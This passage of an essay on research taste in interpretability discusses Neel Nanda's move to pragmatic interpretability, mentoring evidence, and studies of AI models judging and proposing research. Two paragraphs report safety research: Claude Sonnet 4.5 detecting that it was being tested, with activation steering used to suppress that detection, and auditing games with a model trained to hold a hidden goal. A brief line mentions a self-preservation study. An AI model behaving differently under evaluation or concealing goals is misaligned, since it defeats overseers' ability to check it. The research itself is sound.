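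This was less clearly a mistake. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that it had been right to see how far ambition could go, and a long shot can be a good bet even if it fails. The months on sparse autoencoders look more like a mistake, because his team could have compared them with simpler methods much sooner.

Some researchers still defend toy models. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) released a set of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights) on behalf of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The largest model that the centre's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. Hilton argues that people who want full understanding have spent too little time on models this small. This argument is consistent with Nanda's pessimism about reverse engineering, because toy models are an obvious place to start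 only for someone who still hopes for full understanding, and are of little use to someone who has given up on it.

Nanda also writes that he is sure at least one paper he has co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false. This would be likely even with a low error rate, because he co-authors so many papers. If he had co-authored 20 in that time and each had an independent 10% chance of being substantially false, the chance of at least one false paper would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Still, a scholar can't treat his approval as proof that her result is right, especially as he often doesn't read her code.

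### Proxy tasks

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team tries to solve problems that matter directly for making AGI go well, chooses the ones that best suit its skills, and measures progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet.

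In the talk, Nanda gave an example from Anthropic. Its researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, but the model had detected that it was being tested. They compared its activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. By subtracting the difference, they seemed able to stop it from detecting the test. The long-term goal is to do this with much more capable future models, and success on a present model is a proxy that a team can check now.

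Auditing games are an example of a proxy with a known answer. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and had several teams compete to find it, letting only some of them use interpretability tools. The researchers could check each team's answer because they had put the goal there, whereas nobody would know whether a future model had a hidden goal. Teams with the tools came first and third, and a team without them came second. Nanda calls the result a bit ambiguous but thinks highly of the method.

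Proxy tasks speed up feedback on whole research directions, which is the slowest kind of feedback in Nanda's account of taste. His team still lets people follow their curiosity, but Nanda said they aim to check in after two weeks and look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, they try a different approach or problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends starting with simple methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning, and designing new ones only when those have failed. If the team had followed these rules in January 2024, it would probably have compared sparse autoencoders with probes by February.

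A good score on a proxy can also mislead. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, raises Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. A team could get very good at finding hidden goals that other researchers have planted and still miss one that arose on its own. Changing the proxies regularly would reduce this risk, though it would make progress harder to compare over time.

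One commenter on the team's post objected that nobody can tell in advance what the most important breakthroughs will be useful for, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to. Two weeks of free exploration doesn't answer this objection, because a deep idea may take years to produce anything measurable. The pragmatic approach is safer for a beginner, who needs frequent feedback, than for a whole field, where some people can work for years without any.

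The field has nonetheless moved in Nanda's direction. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would also weaken the method that worked well in the self-preservation study.

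Others think Nanda gave up on full understanding too early. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In an early image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers this as a working hypothesis, and being able to read individual neurons is still far from having a guarantee about a whole model. But if the hypothesis holds for language models, researchers can study neurons directly without first untangling them with sparse autoencoders, and full understanding may be less hopeless than Nanda thinks.

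## What evidence is there that taste can be learned this way?

Nanda offers no controlled test of his training methods, but the people he has trained have done well. By his count in the summer of 2025, seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He had supervised 15 papers at top conferences, and all his recent scholars in the main phase of the programme had been joint first authors of a paper at a top conference. Five of the eight in that summer's group had hardly worked on interpretability before.

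### Selected scholars and borrowed taste

Nanda's scholars are far from typical beginners, because he selects them partly for the taste he hopes to teach. A scholar who makes good decisions at the end may therefore have made them at the start. Applicants for his next round spent 12 to 20 hours on a research problem they chose and wrote up what they had learned, and good taste was one of the qualities he looked for. He planned to take about 32 of them into a five-week online phase that ended with a two-week project in pairs, then pick about eight, based largely on how that project went.

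The papers are also weak evidence because a pair can write a good one by relying on Nanda's taste. The alumni's jobs are somewhat better evidence, since people in such jobs have to keep making good decisions after the mentoring stops. But one of the seven, Arthur Conmy, still works for Nanda, and he already had several strong interpretability papers when he became a scholar.

A fairer test could compare the people who just got a place with those who just missed one. Nanda calls his own assessments "super noisy", so the two groups were probably about equally promising. If those who got in chose better projects years later, without his help, that would suggest they had learned something from him. With eight places in each round, the comparison would need many rounds. It would also understate his effect, because he helps some of those who miss out. In the 2025 round, he helped eight to ten of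 them turn their two-week projects into papers.

### Should a student copy a mentor?

Some researchers think that copying a mentor's taste does harm. Christian Szegedy, who blamed most of his research errors on heeding respected mentors, wrote in his reply to Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* that a research idea has to be ahead of everyone else's or defy conventional wisdom. Defying it, he thinks, takes less skill but more courage. If he is right, a student who learns to predict her mentor's ratings may be learning to reject her best ideas.

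Sergey Gorbunov, who also replied, advised graduate students and junior researchers not to listen to advisers at all. He wrote that established researchers have their own agendas and that graduate school is the only place where people can fail as often as they need to. He admitted that his advice could be used against itself.

Olah warned Szegedy of survivorship bias and answered that people differ in scientific maturity. He suspects that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own research agenda from the start, while others would thrive. But he also describes students who bend their interests into something their adviser will accept, and so end up with compromise ideas and lose a chance to build taste. He suggests that they move to another group, or adopt their current group's interests for a while and exercise their judgment within them. Nanda concedes that many mentors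 have poor or ill-suited taste.

Gorbunov's worry about agendas applies more to a mentor's verdicts than to his reasons. A student who hears only that an idea is boring may learn just what her mentor likes, but she can check his claim that her experiment can't separate difficulty from length. Nanda's exercises cover the mentor's reasoning as well as his answer, and a student can learn to predict both without adopting either.

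*Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) provides some large-scale evidence on what mentors pass on. It uses records of nearly 40,000 scientists to compare students whose mentors later won a prize with similar students whose mentors had similar records but never won one. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become scientific stars. Since the mentors had not yet won, the students could not have benefited from the prize's prestige while they trained.

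But the most successful students worked on original topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors. This fits both Nanda's view that skill can pass from mentor to student and Szegedy's view that students shouldn't simply follow their mentors. The students weren't assigned at random, though, so some may already have had the taste to recognise an exceptional mentor before the prize committees did.

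### When intuition deserves trust

A mentor's labels are only useful if his own intuition is sound. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make decisions, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the cues the expert notices predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Without these, people can feel just as sure and be wrong. Kahneman and Klein also noted that professionals may have skill in some of their tasks and little in others.

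Tactical taste meets both conditions fairly well, because the same bugs and confounds recur across experiments and a researcher often finds out within days that she missed one. Strategic taste meets both poorly, because what makes a project good changes as the field moves on and feedback on a choice of project takes months. Nanda's early enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders is an example of an experienced researcher misjudging a strategic question.

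Nanda wants beginners to borrow a mentor's judgment on big decisions because they get little feedback of their own, but the mentor learned to make those decisions from similarly poor feedback, which is a difficulty for his account. Nanda himself gets more feedback because he supervises many people. If 32 people work in pairs, he can see how 16 short projects turn out in two weeks, far more than a researcher working alone could run.

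Even so, he sees a biased sample. When he persuades a pair to drop a direction, he usually doesn't learn whether it would have worked, so his mistaken rejections are much harder to discover than his mistaken approvals. Olah's suggestion to watch what happens when other people try the same idea would help mentors too.

### Do experts' ratings predict results?

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of ideas with what happened when people carried the ideas out. Experts had already scored 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by an AI system. Each of 43 researchers received one at random within a topic they had chosen, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing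 where the ideas came from.

Before the experiments, the AI system's ideas had an average overall score of 5.4 out of 10, against 4.6 for the human ideas. Afterwards they averaged 3.4 against 4.0. With so few projects, this reversal could be chance, but it is clearer that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more. Before the experiments, reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. One called an idea "pretty hard to predict" and said that everything depended on how the experiments turned out. Afterwards nearly all reviewers considered the results, and they also noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements that the first reviewers had mostly overlooked.

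For a student who wants a mentor to rate her ideas, the correlation between early and late scores matters more than the averages. Among the human ideas, the correlation between the overall scores was only 0.158. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the chance that an idea rated above the median also ends up above it is

1/2 + arcsin(0.158)/π ≈ 0.55,

where 0.5 would be a coin toss. In the information-theory calculation above, a mentor who is right 70% of the time can match the yes-or-no feedback from four finished projects with 34 verdicts. One who is right 55% of the time needs more than 500.

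These numbers are very uncertain. With 19 ideas, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.57. The top of that range corresponds to being right 69% of the time, so 70% is an optimistic assumption on this evidence.

The final scores are also opinions, which makes the early ratings look worse than they are. Carrying out an idea should not change its novelty much, yet the early and late novelty scores of the human ideas were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.08). Much of the mismatch probably comes from disagreement among reviewers. A mentor who knows the student and her problem might also predict better than a stranger, and prompting projects may be harder or easier to predict than interpretability projects. Still, the study is a reason for students to give more weight to a mentor's explanation than to his score out of 10.

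### What AI models can learn from labels

Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a network in training, and people have since trained networks on something close to taste. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited far more than the other. A language model read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and predicted which paper had more citations, and training rewarded correct predictions. One model's accuracy on 1,000 test pairs rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, counting an answer as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders of presentation.

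The model's accuracy on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, rose from 71.7% to 83.1%, so it had not just memorised famous papers. It also got better at predicting which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores, although it had trained only on citations. When Tong and colleagues trained a version on computer science alone, its accuracy on physics papers rose by 6.5 percentage points, compared with 16.8 for the version trained on all fields. This fits Nanda's remark that taste often translates poorly between fields, though some of it clearly carries over.

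So a learner can improve its judgment of research from labels alone, without doing any research. But each doubling of the data added only about the same amount of accuracy. No student will get hundreds of thousands of verdicts from a mentor, so students also need the mentor's reasons.

The task also covers only a small part of what Nanda means by taste. Citations partly measure how popular a topic is, and a flawed paper can collect plenty of them. The model's inputs are abstracts of finished work, which usually state the results, whereas a person has to choose a project before anyone knows the results. Projects that failed and never became papers are missing from the data. A model also can't learn from titles and abstracts whether an odd plot is worth a day's work, or when to give up.

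Tong and colleagues also used a trained judge to teach a second model to propose ideas. Three other language models chose its ideas over those of its untrained version about 80% of the time, but nobody carried out any of the ideas. Given the results of Si and colleagues, these ratings are weak evidence that the ideas were good. The second model can also pick up the judge's blind spots, like a student who imitates a single mentor.

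### Proposing ideas is harder

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents come up with the ideas that human researchers go on to pursue. They collected the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. Agents built on six language models searched it and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with 11,566 papers from 2026. The team measured how far a proposal's references overlapped with a paper's. Another language model judged whether the proposal and the paper agreed on the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, with more weight on the parts that rarely match.

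Human papers don't match each other closely either, so Zhong and colleagues used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human baseline. The agents reached about 26% of that baseline on references and 18% on ideas. In one area, agents with an assigned topic and access to each other's work covered most of the tasks and most of the methods in the human papers, but only about half of the task-method combinations. The agents' proposals were much more likely to share a paper's problem than its approach. Generating more proposals and giving the agents more information about the field did little to close the gap.

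A low match could mean that the agents had different and equally good taste, and Zhong and colleagues say they measure agreement with a community's choices rather than scientific merit. To check quality, they had 11 reviewers assess 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers scored 71 for expected success and the proposals 50. The proposals with no human counterpart scored lowest, at 47, so on the whole they don't look like overlooked opportunities.

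That comparison probably favours the papers. Reviewers saw each paper's abstract, and an abstract that reports results makes success easy to predict. They also correctly labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated. Most of the six models were small or cheap, so the study is a poor guide to what the best models can do. Reviewers rated Llama 4 Scout lowest, but it matched more human ideas than any other model.

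These models had learned from enormous amounts of text and could search a whole field's literature, yet they rarely arrived at the approaches that researchers chose. This matters for Nanda's analogy because it may be easier to learn from reading alone which problems people care about than how to approach them. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody trained these models specifically to propose research.

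### Designing experiments, and ranking taste

AI models do much better at the part of taste with the fastest feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development. Participants designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so programming skill hardly mattered. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time. The best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

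This pattern fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, as scoring usually took under ten minutes and had little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the ratio for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts never faced the harder version. The best experts were also still more careful about noise. They measured early how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any single improvement smaller than that, while one leading model rarely repeated an experiment.

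One result bears on Nanda's advice to write down predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. Before an experiment, it then often predicted the results in numbers and listed the conditions under which it would stop. Its efficiency was 1.38 times as high, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, so there may have been no improvement. It also thought for longer and searched the literature more widely, so any gain might not come from the predictions.

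A reader commenting on Nanda's post on taste asked whether it makes sense to rank taste in percentiles, as *AI 2027* does. *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might automate AI research, describes a hypothetical AI coder with taste at the 25th percentile and estimates that a leading company's best researchers have about three times the taste of its median researcher. Jaffe and Sherburn's ratio provides a unit for such comparisons, since someone with twice the taste needs half the computing time. But the ratios often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks, so a researcher's rank could depend heavily on which tasks the test included.

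They also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a later forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It uses skill at designing experiments as a proxy for taste as a whole, so the date would be too early if AI models improve more slowly at choosing problems. There is no comparable unit yet for skill at choosing problems, and a percentile means little when experts disagree about how to rank proposals as often as they did in Baig and colleagues' study.
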